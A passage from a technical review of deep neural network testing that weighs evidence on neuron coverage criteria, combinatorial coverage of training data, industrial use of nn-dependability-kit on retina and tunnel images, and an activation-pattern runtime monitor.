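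A companion paper, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019), explains why the analogy with code fails. It gives two reasons why code coverage works. Inputs that execute the same part of a program tend to fail together or not at all, so a tester can avoid duplicates. Trying to cover every part also leads the tester to corner cases where rare errors may occur. Networks lack the first property, because an image that the network classifies correctly can share a cell with an adversarial one, so testing one input in a cell gives little assurance about the others.

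In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) came closer to the comparison missing from DeepCT. They added a term to each of two well-known attack algorithms to reward more varied neuron activity. This raises neuron coverage while leaving the attack much the same. They then judged the resulting test sets by the defects they detected, how natural the images looked, and whether the network's wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes.

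In most configurations, higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer defects, images that looked less natural and more biased answers. This is good evidence against using plain neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to measure existing test sets, because an attack that must also activate more neurons has a second goal that can compete with the first. The finding also concerns only the simplest coverage criterion.

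### Test sets of equal size

As with ordinary software, test set size alone can create a correlation between coverage and faults. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) report that ResNet-20 had a multisection coverage of 58.5% with 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding another 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%. The increase with adversarial images may therefore reflect the larger test set rather than faults.

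They therefore compared test sets of the same size. Their study used nine pairs of networks and data sets, including LeNet-5 on MNIST, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two networks that predict steering for a car and one that recognises spoken words. For each pair and each method of producing adversarial inputs, they assembled 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, each a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. Sets of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

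For each criterion, Chen and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. This coefficient measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They call a correlation moderate if it is at least 0.4. Across 29 combinations of network, data and attack, neuron coverage never reached that level. Strong activation coverage reached it in five cases, the most of any criterion that counts neurons. Multisection coverage reached it in one case and correlated negatively in 13.

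Surprise coverage did better. One version, which estimates how unlikely an input's activations are given those for the training data, had a correlation of at least 0.4 in 13 of the 29 cases. However, this result depends on the upper limit the tester sets on surprise. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation under FGSM fell from 0.91 to 0.08 for LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. Testers have no reliable way to choose the right limit in advance, so they could not count on getting the favourable figures.

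The correlation also depended on the attack. For ResNet-20, the correlation for strong activation coverage was 0.72 with FGSM but 0.14 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. FGSM does not minimize its changes, so it more easily drives neurons beyond their training range, which is what strong activation coverage counts.

Sign-sign coverage, a criterion modelled on MC/DC, was too slow to include in the main study. Chen and colleagues tested it separately on VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 200 test sets of 1,000 images and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54), but this result comes from one network and one attack.

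Usman and colleagues observed the opposite on MNIST. They replaced up to 10% of 1,000 clean images with FGSM examples, using changes of up to 0.30, and sign-sign coverage rose. Coverage also rose under nine of the other 13 criteria and settings they tried.

They then repeated the test with poisoned images, which carry a small white square. An attacker has tampered with the training data so that the network reads any digit with the square as a 7. Coverage rose in only five settings and fell in four, although accuracy dropped about as much as before, from 98.5% to 89.6% with the poisoned images and from 98.2% to 88.5% with the adversarial ones. The criteria therefore seem to respond to the kind of change in the image, whether or not that change makes the network fail. A white square can change the network's answer without pushing many neurons into unusual states.

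In another experiment, Usman and colleagues compared sets of 800 clean images drawn from one to ten digit classes. Coverage was highest for the set with all ten digits in 11 of the 14 settings, while accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5%. Coverage can thus reveal that a test set lacks variety when accuracy does not, although here counting the labels would have revealed this too.

### What counts as a fault

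All these studies count wrong answers or adversarial inputs rather than distinct faults. In ordinary software, a hundred crashes caused by one faulty line of code count as one fault, and testers want to find as many different faults as possible. A network has no faulty line, and developers usually repair it by retraining. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate errors with different causes.

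Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count faults in this sense. They used six pairs of networks and data sets, covering handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and small colour photographs. The networks were right on 83% to 88% of the test images. The procedure had four steps:

1. Collect the images that the network misclassified in the training and test data.
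2. Describe each image by 512 features from a separate image network, together with its correct label and the label the network gave it.
3. Compress these descriptions and let a clustering program group similar errors.
4. Count each cluster as one fault.

Clustering the errors gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check the clusters, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took each of the ten largest, retrained two of the networks on 85% of its errors, and tested them on its remaining errors and on those in other clusters. On average, the two retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining errors in the same cluster, but only 28% and 30% of the errors in other clusters. Errors in the same cluster thus seem to share a cause to some extent.

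The clustering program found no group for some of the errors, up to about 9% of those in the test data, and the study left these out. This is a drawback for safety work, because an isolated error may be the kind of rare case that a safety team most wants to find.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets of ordinary images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. They calculated the correlation between the number of fault clusters in a set and its score on seven coverage criteria, in 210 configurations. The table compares their results with those of the study that counted adversarial inputs. The standards differ between the two columns, because with only 60 test sets a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant.

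| Criterion | Correlation of at least 0.4 with the share of adversarial inputs | Significant positive correlation with fault clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 | 2 of 30 |
| Multisection coverage | 1 of 29 | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k coverage | 2 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 3 of 29 | 2 of 30 |
| Strong activation coverage | 5 of 29 | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | 13 of 29 | 3 of 30 |
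| Surprise coverage, by distance | 5 of 25 | 0 of 30 |

Of the 210 correlations with fault clusters, 18 were positive and significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be a slight relationship, but no criterion showed it consistently. The fall for surprise coverage is the most informative. Surprise coverage often responds to adversarial inputs but has little connection with the faults that ordinary images reveal.

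Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend geometric diversity instead, which measures the volume that the images' features span. It correlated positively and significantly with fault clusters in all 30 configurations. However, the same separate image network supplied the features for both the diversity score and the clusters, so a varied test set might touch more clusters almost by construction. To check a related risk, the researchers grouped all the test images, whether the tested network got them right or wrong. They found no positive link between the number of these groups in a test set and its number of faults. This check is reassuring but covers only two networks.

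The correlations for geometric diversity are also modest, between 0.25 and 0.39 for four of the six pairings of a network with a data set. With 60 test sets, sampling error alone should make these correlations vary by about 0.12 either way, so their closeness is surprising. An independent repeat would be worthwhile before a team relies on the measure.

The results depended heavily on how faults were defined. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted every wrong answer separately and found that the number of errors did not correlate significantly with diversity or coverage. They concluded that repeated errors with the same cause had obscured the relationship. However, the advantage of diversity may appear only when faults are defined by image similarity.

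Li and colleagues question whether testing should search for individual faults at all. A network that learns from examples will make some mistakes, and a single mistake does little to help an engineer repair it. They argue that testing should estimate how often the network will be wrong where it will be used. Such an estimate suits a hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic network works on its own patients and scanners. It is less complete for a car, because an average error rate does not distinguish a missed pedestrian from a misread billboard.

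### Replies to the critics

Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which code coverage, too, had only a low to moderate correlation with test effectiveness among test sets of equal size. But code coverage has another use that does not depend on correlation. If no test executes a statement, the tests cannot reveal a fault in it, and a programmer can write a test that executes it. A neuron that no test activates does not point to a missing test in the same way.

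A team may also use coverage to decide whether to collect more tests, and holding test set size constant leaves out that use. But if coverage rises mainly because there are more images, the team could count the images instead.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs are mostly unrealistic, so a criterion that responds to them need not respond to ordinary errors. It also follows that a criterion that doesn't respond to them might still help with ordinary errors. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested sets of ordinary images alone. None of the 61 correlations reached 0.4, and 45 were not significant.

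That result is weaker evidence against coverage than it appears. LeNet-5 classifies 98.7% of the MNIST test images correctly, so a random set of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, give or take four. The differences between sets are therefore mostly chance, and no criterion could predict them well. Chen and colleagues also say the weak correlations are probably due to the small number of errors. The study with fault clusters has a similar limitation because it also used random samples. A stronger test would compare sets chosen to differ, such as images from one district and images from a whole country.

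The most persuasive defence of coverage is that it can guide the generation or selection of tests even if it is a poor score. Yuan and colleagues' search with Neural Coverage, for example, produced far more misclassified images than random alteration did. Such a search only needs to produce errors, so its coverage figure does not have to be meaningful afterwards. The negative results for plain neuron coverage show that the benefit depends on the criterion.

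Neuron activations can also help a team decide which images to label. Li and colleagues had a large collection of unlabelled images from the setting where the network was used. They divided the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections, then chose a small sample of images whose activations were distributed over these sections in the same way as in the whole collection. They labelled the sample and used it to estimate the network's accuracy.

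Twenty experiments tested the method on networks for digits, steering and ImageNet photographs. The variance of its estimate was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of a purely random sample of the same size, so in most cases it needed only about half as many labels for the same precision. It also worked on networks damaged by swapping some of the training labels. Choosing images by the network's confidence worked even better on undamaged networks, but about three times worse than random selection on damaged ones.

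Li and colleagues show that maximising coverage amounts to treating every section as equally likely, while their method gives common activations more weight than rare ones, so its success is not evidence for coverage in the usual sense. They also tried choosing images by their surprise values and found this ineffective.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer criteria have not changed this result. Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey still lists the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. LeCov and Neural Coverage measure a network's activity in finer detail, but a finer measure can respond as strongly to harmless changes as to harmful ones.

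Ren and colleagues' experiments with language models suggest that this happens in practice, since harmful alterations raised coverage hardly more than harmless ones. Their work extends the negative result from the image studies to a different kind of network and input, though it is not an exact replication.

Kim and colleagues defend coverage by arguing that high fault detection need not mean high coverage. If they are right, coverage should measure how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised, regardless of the number of errors, and most of these correlations would be irrelevant. This position is coherent, but a development team would then need some other reason to believe that raising coverage makes the product safer, and the experiments so far do not provide one.

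None of these correlation studies includes neuron t-way coverage, nn-dependability-kit's own measure of neuron combinations. Chen and colleagues left it for future work, and Ren and colleagues considered it to require too much computation. A small test would be feasible, since a layer of 64 neurons has only 8,064 on-off combinations of two neurons. So far, the main evidence that neuron t-way coverage helps to find faults is the DeepCT experiment, which used 50 selected seeds.

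## Experiments on coverage of training and test data

A team can measure the coverage of its data before training a network. Researchers at Virginia Tech, MITRE (a non-profit research organisation) and NIST (the US standards institute) have tested whether models make more errors on combinations of conditions missing from their training data. SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary of this work, explains that training data can include every type of object and still leave out many combinations of attributes, such as colour and reflectivity.

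### Comparing one data set with another

Plain t-way coverage compares a data set with a list of everything possible. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced set difference coverage, which compares two data sets with each other. For test data T and training data S, it is:

(number of t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (number of t-way combinations in T)

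The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data, and 1 if they contain none.

The documentation of *CODEX*, a Python package from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute, gives a small example with two sets of four animals.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Ecosystem | Data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean | Both |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods | Both |
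| Owl | No | No | Woods | Both |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean | First only |
| Arctic fox | Yes | Yes | Arctic | Second only |

The first set contains 10 different pairs of values and the second contains 11. Two of the second set's pairs, hair with arctic and live birth with arctic, are missing from the first, so the set difference is 2/11, or 18%. Only one of the first set's pairs, hair with ocean, is missing from the second, so the set difference in the other direction is 1/10, or 10%. The two usually differ, so a report should state the direction.

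Values that occur in neither set affect plain coverage but not these figures. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) allows only two ecosystems, so the first set's four animals cover 10 of 12 pairs (83%). CODEX also lists desert and arctic, so the same animals cover 10 of 20 pairs (50%).

The first practical example concerned aircraft in aerial images. *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) reports about 22,000 images from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California. A network trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, while a network trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy on the southern ones. Virginia Tech's 2024 slides, also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the coverage figures. The southern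 data lacked 12% of the northern pairs, and the northern data lacked only 2% of the southern pairs. The northern set was less than half the size, so its better coverage was not due to having more images. But this is one comparison between two regions, and a measure unrelated to accuracy would have had a 50% chance of matching the result.

### Rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues tried the measure on seven versions of the same images. They trained a network on 9,000 upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits that they had rotated by up to 90 degrees. Four factors described each image:

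- the digit, from 0 to 9
- whether the digit contains a circle, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do
- the average brightness, in four groups
- the image's region on a map produced by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Cody and colleagues trained one on upright digits, reduced its 32 numbers per image to two, and divided the resulting map into 25 squares. Each image has one value for each of the four factors, which makes six pairs of values. An image is uncovered if at least one of its pairs appears in no upright image.

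| Angle | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Uncovered images out of 10,000 | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| 15° | 0.95 | 7% | 4% | 161 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 5% | 6% | 375 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 10% | 9% | 1,683 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 7% | 15% | 2,126 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
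| 75° | 0.20 | 7% | 25% | 2,457 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 9% | 28% | 3,152 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

(The paper prints 2,547 uncovered images at 75 degrees, but the two groups would then add up to 10,090.)

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle. This is the most useful result of the study, because a team could use it to assemble a hard test set. However, coverage was a poor guide to which images were safe, because about three quarters of the errors at 45 degrees were on covered images.

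The share of test pairs missing from training did not rise steadily with error, although it seems the natural measure of unfamiliarity. It was 7% at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, where accuracy was 0.95, 0.27 and 0.20. Only the share of training pairs missing from the test data rose at every step. This measure is awkward to use in practice because it also depends on the size of the test set. A hundred test images will lack most of the training pairs even if they come from the same source.

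The correlation also depended on the autoencoder, a second network that supplied the region factor. In initial experiments without this factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. This is unsurprising, since the region factor responds to rotation, whereas rotating an image does not change its digit and hardly changes its brightness. The circle factor could not have helped either, because it follows from the digit. If the training data include a 6 in some region of the map, they also include a digit with a circle in that region.

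Cody and colleagues also tried treating every image in a region as uncovered if the region contained any uncovered image. At 45 degrees the gap in accuracy shrank to 0.55 against 0.39, and at 75 and 90 degrees the network did slightly better on the images treated as uncovered. The combination of digit and region therefore carried information that the region alone did not. But the digit is also the correct answer, so a team could not calculate the combined measure for unlabelled images from the road.

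### Training on three angles

Cody and colleagues then compared two training sets. One had 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and the other had 4,000 at each of 0, 15 and 30 degrees, or 12,000 in all. Both networks reached 99% accuracy on new digits at 15 degrees. The first training set left 1,337 of 30,000 digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees uncovered, and the second left 232. With the second set, accuracy rose from 75% to 85% on covered images and fell from 30% to 23% on uncovered ones. Overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%.

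The improvement is real, but better coverage may not be the cause. The second network had a third more training images, and one of its training angles, 30 degrees, was also a test angle. Each angle had only 10,000 images, so the test at 30 degrees appears to have included the 4,000 the network had trained on.

The nearer angles alone could explain the improvement. The test angles were 15, 30 and 45 degrees away from the first training set. The network trained on upright digits had an average accuracy of 0.71 at those distances, close to the 0.73 observed here. The nearest angles in the second training set were 0, 15 and 30 degrees away, and the upright network averaged 0.90 at those distances. A fairer experiment would use the same angles and the same number of images in both sets, selecting the images by coverage for one set and at random for the other.

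### A rebuttal that misses its target

Cody and colleagues say the correlation they found clearly falsifies a finding in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, in which Li and colleagues reported no correlation between a network's structural coverage and the number of errors on natural images. Cody and colleagues argue that describing the data amounts to describing the network's input layer, so evidence about data can answer a criticism of neuron coverage.

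The argument is unconvincing. The neurons of an input layer hold pixel values, which Cody and colleagues avoided because combinations of them mean little. Their factors are instead summaries, two of which come from the correct label. They also measured the difference between two data sets, whereas Li and colleagues measured the share of a network's possible states that a test set reaches. The correlation found with the first measure therefore does not refute the lack of correlation found with the second.

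The results contradict the broader claim that no coverage measure can correlate with error. But Li and colleagues directed their criticism at structural criteria, and Cody and colleagues concede that this criticism may be true of tools such as DeepCT. The two findings are compatible, because neuron coverage can be a poor guide to errors even when a well-chosen description of the data is a useful one.

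### Factors that a network learns

If the autoencoder supplied the decisive factor, a team might use a neural network to find all the factors. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposed using a variational autoencoder for this, which learns to represent each image with a few roughly independent numbers called latent variables. Training pushes each variable towards a standard normal distribution (a bell curve), so a tester can divide each variable into intervals of equal probability and count combinations of intervals, as with combinations of weather and road surface.

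Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, turned the idea into a complete method with four steps:

1. A separate detector discards test inputs that do not resemble the training data.
2. The autoencoder converts each remaining input into latent variables.
3. The program assigns each variable to an interval.
4. It counts the t-way combinations of intervals and divides by the number that can plausibly occur.

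One example of the variables comes from a collection of simple shapes, each an image of 4,096 pixels. The autoencoder described them with six variables. Judged by eye, five corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth was noise that the method can ignore. Nine variables with 20 intervals each would give 512 billion full combinations but at most 672,000 triples.

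The detector discards strange inputs, so unrealistic images do not raise coverage as they can with neuron coverage. *TEASMA* (2023) also points out this advantage. Dola and colleagues report that their coverage correlates positively with the number of inputs that reveal faults. This is encouraging, but such correlations are convincing only for test sets of equal size.

The filter has a serious drawback for safety work. If a team collected data only in sunshine, the autoencoder would learn no variable for snow, and the detector would probably discard any snowy test image. Coverage could then reach 100% without any images of snow. The method measures variety within the data a team already has, so it cannot replace a list of operating conditions that engineers draw up from the product's requirements.

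A gap in latent coverage is easier to fill than a gap in neuron coverage, because the autoencoder's second half can turn any point back into an image. The test generator CIT4DNN (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) builds a covering array over the intervals, picks a point for each row and converts it into an image. It can also restrict the points to improbable parts of the latent space to produce rare inputs. Dola and colleagues cite a fatal Tesla crash as a reason for testing rare inputs. Autopilot did not detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky.

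The covering array depends only on the number of variables and intervals, so testers can reuse it for other data and reorder its columns to get new tests. (In one example, the paper counts 362,879 distinct orders for nine values of which two are equal. The correct number is 9!/2, or 181,440, which is still plenty.)

Compared with SINVAD, another tool based on a generative network, CIT4DNN reached nine times the coverage, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs, it found 111 times as many faults. The fault counts are better evidence than the coverage advantage, which largely follows from CIT4DNN constructing its tests to reach 100% on that measure. However, inputs that are rare in latent space are not necessarily rare on the road, and someone still has to check that the generated pictures are recognisable.

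*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) generates tests with an autoencoder that produces discrete codes instead of continuous variables.

### Metric learning

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman tried another way to improve the factors. Metric learning transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They applied three such methods to six tabular datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, and divided the values of each resulting feature into five groups. They then classified the test examples with three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network.

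For each classifier, they calculated the share of training combinations missing from the correctly classified examples and from the misclassified ones. They took a larger difference between the two shares as a sign that coverage predicts errors better. Across six data sets and three values of t, the best of the three methods beat the original features in 10 of 18 cases, equalled them in 5 and did worse in 3, all on the rice data.

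The design probably exaggerates the link between coverage and error, because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes and a small group of examples lacks more of the training combinations than a large one. The wine test set has about 36 examples, and a decision tree with 85% accuracy misclassifies about five of them. With 13 features in five groups each, there are 1,950 possible pairs, and five wines contain at most 390 of them, even if those wines are typical.

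Two of the paper's observations fit this explanation. The difference tended to grow with accuracy, and it was close to zero in only one case, a decision tree with 48% accuracy on the yeast data. That tree's right and wrong answers formed groups of nearly equal size.

The comparison also favoured metric learning, because the methods learned their transformations from all the data, including the test labels, and only the best of the three methods counted in each case. Comparing the misclassified examples with equally large random samples of correctly classified ones would be more informative.

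### Choosing what to label

Labelling is expensive, so a team with many unlabelled images has to choose which to label first. Choosing images with combinations that the labelled data lack did not help when Cody and colleagues tried it on rotated digits. They took a network trained on upright digits and continued its training on these uncovered images at 60, 75 or 90 degrees, but accuracy did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample gave lower accuracy than the random sample alone.

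Their explanation is that uncovered images are isolated edge cases, and that fitting them distorts how the network treats ordinary images. Drawing images from the whole of each region where uncovered ones occurred worked better than purely random selection. But these images seem to have been added to the random sample, so part of the benefit may come from having more data. The experiment also used the digit in each image as a factor, which a team choosing images to label would not yet know.

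The California data gave a more favourable result. Lanus and Freeman report that researchers retrained a network on its original images plus a few from the new region. Accuracy was higher when they used set difference coverage to choose the new images than when they chose the same number at random. The result may differ from the one for the digits because the network kept training on all its original data.

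*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* is the most systematic study of this use. Katragadda and colleagues scored each unlabelled example by the combinations it would add, counting 1/t for each missing combination of t values. An example with two new pairs and one new triple scores 2/2 + 1/3, or 1.33. They used this score both alone and multiplied by a model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the example. They used a random forest to guide the choice of examples, then trained two other kinds of model on the same labels.

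The table gives median results over six data sets for five of the seven methods, on a scale where higher is better.

| Method of choosing examples | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.455 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.498 | 0.129 | 0.003 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.797 | 0.622 | 0.854 |
| Coverage | 0.160 | 0.344 | 0.534 |
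| Coverage × model's uncertainty | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.908 |

Coverage alone did worse than random selection for the random forest on four of the six data sets. Coverage combined with uncertainty did better than either method alone, especially when other models reused the labels. The scale exaggerates the differences. In eight cases where switching to another model improved performance, the combined method always beat random selection, but by less than 2% in seven of them.

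These data sets are unusually well suited to coverage because each is a table of a few features, such as the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board, and each feature has a fixed set of values. The features are the model's inputs, so nobody had to choose factors. Katragadda and colleagues did not test neural networks. For images, the experiments so far support using coverage as one consideration when choosing what to label, alongside a random sample or the model's uncertainty.

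### How often a combination occurs

Like plain t-way coverage, set difference coverage counts a combination as present even if it occurs only once, but a network usually needs many examples of a combination to learn it. The Virginia Tech slides mention a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that instead detected snow, because its training images included no huskies in snow.

Adding one such image might not help. If a team has 499 wolves in snow, 499 huskies on grass, one wolf on grass and one husky in snow, all four pairs are present and coverage is 100%. But a network that calls every animal in snow a wolf and every animal on grass a husky would be right on 998 of the 1,000 images.

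The rotated digits also suggest that the frequency of missing combinations in the test data matters. The share of test pairs missing from training did not reliably predict accuracy, but the number of test images with a missing pair rose at every angle, from 161 to 3,152. Changing the training angles reduced the share of missing pairs only from 7.8% to 7.0%, but cut the number of images with a missing pair by more than four fifths. A missing combination has little effect on average accuracy if hardly any test images contain it, though even a rare one can be important for a car.

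In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (2025), Lanus, Lee and colleagues from Virginia Tech and NIST varied how unevenly combinations occurred in the training data and observed the effect on several classical learning algorithms. Uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. The pilot used one data set and no deep networks, so it gives developers no target for how often each combination should occur. CODEX can already display the frequency of each combination and a model's performance on it, which is more informative than a single percentage.

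### Which factors to count

According to the CODEX documentation, coverage is only as helpful as the list of factors is accurate. If a team supplies no list, the program derives one from the data, and conditions missing from the data may then never appear as gaps. Lanus and Freeman add that including unimportant factors can be as misleading as leaving out important ones.

Virginia Tech researchers tested the importance of factors on RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. They built a test set containing every combination. For each combination, they trained a new network on data that excluded it, keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. They compared the network's results on test images with and without that combination. The slides give p-values, the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. Precision is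 the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft the network finds.

| Factor | p-value for precision | p-value for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome, such as desert or forest | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Satellite's viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

Lanus and Freeman conclude that biome, hour and resolution affected both measures, season affected only recall, and viewing angle affected neither. With ten tests, a stricter threshold of 0.005 would be prudent, and only biome and hour meet it. The p-values also do not measure how much performance changed.

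If a team counted viewing angle, gaps that hardly matter would lower its coverage. Leaving out biome could let it report full coverage for a network trained without any desert data. The experiment is the most direct way to find out which factors to count, but for the highway example, with its 57 pairs of values, a team would have to train 57 networks.

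## Reports from a medical project and a road tunnel project

Two companies used nn-dependability-kit in 2019 and 2020 on networks intended for products. Ubotica, an Irish company, trained a network to look for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. ISSD wanted its tunnel safety system to recognise incidents, such as stationary vehicles, in camera images. fortiss supported both teams through FED4SAE, a European programme that connects small companies with research centres.

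Neither team used t-way coverage over operating conditions, which requires every image to be labelled with those conditions. Ubotica trained its network on 35,000 freely available images that experts had already classified by disease, and adding labels for camera model or sharpness would probably have taken a lot of extra work. The tunnel team had less reason to omit the measure, since a fixed camera's position and the time of each frame are easy to record. The two projects therefore provide no evidence about t-way coverage, the measure with the strongest mathematical case. The Japanese research institute AIST did examine training data coverage in a trial of a system that finds scratches and dents in metal products. It describes the trial in its *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第 2 版*, a guideline on machine learning quality. Images of defects were scarce, so AIST looked at how well artificially altered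 copies covered the possibilities.

### Retina images: coverage as a reason to prune

During training, the retina team measured neuron pair coverage (neuron t-way coverage with t = 2) separately for diseased cases. It rose to 0.64 at epoch 20, meaning after 20 passes through the training data, and fell to 0.34 at epoch 110. (The published table misprints the last value.)

These figures indicate how many neurons still responded to differences between diseased images. A pair of neurons has four possible on-off combinations. If neither neuron changes state, the pair shows one combination. If only one changes, it shows two, and if both change, it shows between two and four. In a large layer, a coverage of 0.64 therefore means that at least 60% of the neurons changed state from one diseased image to another, while a coverage of 0.34 means that only 17% to 20% did.

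The team concluded that the network was larger than necessary and pruned it, which means removing neurons or connections. A 74% reduction lowered accuracy from 0.770 to 0.769. The smaller network could run on a chip inside the retinal camera. In the interview *deep learning how artificial neural networks can support diagnostics*, Holger Pfeifer of fortiss explains that Ubotica wanted this because sending patients' images to a cloud service raises privacy concerns.

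The result shows that the original network had a great deal of spare capacity. It is much weaker evidence that coverage is a good guide to pruning, although fortiss' *Success story NNDK* credits the reduction to the coverage metric. Many networks can lose a large share of their weights without much harm, and a common pruning method removes the smallest ones. To test whether coverage helped, the team would have had to prune a second copy of the network by 74% with that method and compare the two.

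A neuron that lowers coverage may also be one the network needs. Removing a ReLU neuron that is off for every image does not change the network's answers on those images, but a neuron that is always on still passes on a varying value. A neuron that is on for every diseased image and off for every healthy one would be the most useful in the network, yet it lowers coverage for the diseased class because it never changes state within that class. A team that wants to prune by activity should look at both classes together and separate the neurons that are always off from those that are always on.

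Overall accuracy is also a crude check for a screening tool. It could stay at 0.77 while the pruned network missed more disease and raised fewer false alarms. If three quarters of the images were healthy, a program that labeled every image "healthy" would score 0.75.

### Noise on the retina

In the perturbation tests, Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel's value by a small random amount, lowered the network's confidence on diseased cases by about 50%. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered its confidence on healthy cases by about 80%.

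The network has only two possible answers, so if its confidence that a healthy image is healthy falls by 80%, at most 20% remains and it classifies the image as diseased. If 80% is the average loss, at least 60% of the healthy images must have changed to the wrong answer. A plausible explanation for the two effects is that isolated black and white pixels can imitate early signs of the disease, such as tiny dark spots and bright deposits, while general graininess can hide them. A developer could test this by checking which parts of the noisy images influence the network's answer.

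These are the most useful results from the retina project because each suggests an action the team could take. The team could measure how much of each kind of noise the camera produces, then filter it out or train the network on it. A filter that removes isolated dots might also remove small signs of disease, so the team would have to test again on diseased cases.

### The runtime monitor

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) details the kit's runtime monitor, which warns when an activation pattern is unfamiliar. The monitor keeps a separate set of patterns for each class, taken only from training images that the network classified correctly. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor looks for the image's pattern in that class's set.

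A monitor that accepted only exact matches would warn too often, so developers can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. If the stored pattern is 001, allowing a difference of one neuron adds 101, 011 and 000. Storing the patterns in a binary decision diagram keeps the search fast, but the diagram becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, developers can monitor only the neurons that most influence the class in question.

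Cheng and colleagues tested one monitor on handwritten digits and another on traffic signs. The traffic sign monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. They published percentages, which correspond to the following counts if there were 10,000 digits and 240 signs.

| Test | Allowed difference | Warnings | Errors among the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) |
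| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) |
| Stop sign | 0 | 79 | 8 (10%) |
| Stop sign | 1 | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Stop sign | 2 | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Stop sign | 3 | 11 | 6 (55%) |

With a larger allowed difference, each warning is more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor misses more errors. Of the digit network's 119 errors, the strictest monitor caught 82 (69%) and the most lenient caught 19 (16%). The 55% for stop signs is based on only 11 warnings, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

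Cheng and colleagues recommend using labelled validation images to choose the allowed difference, increasing it until a warning is likely to mean an error. Their published figures also come from validation images, so results on new images would probably be somewhat worse. They also stress that a warning always means the stored set contains no similar pattern. That guarantee is useful to a certifier, but it does not show whether the answer is correct.

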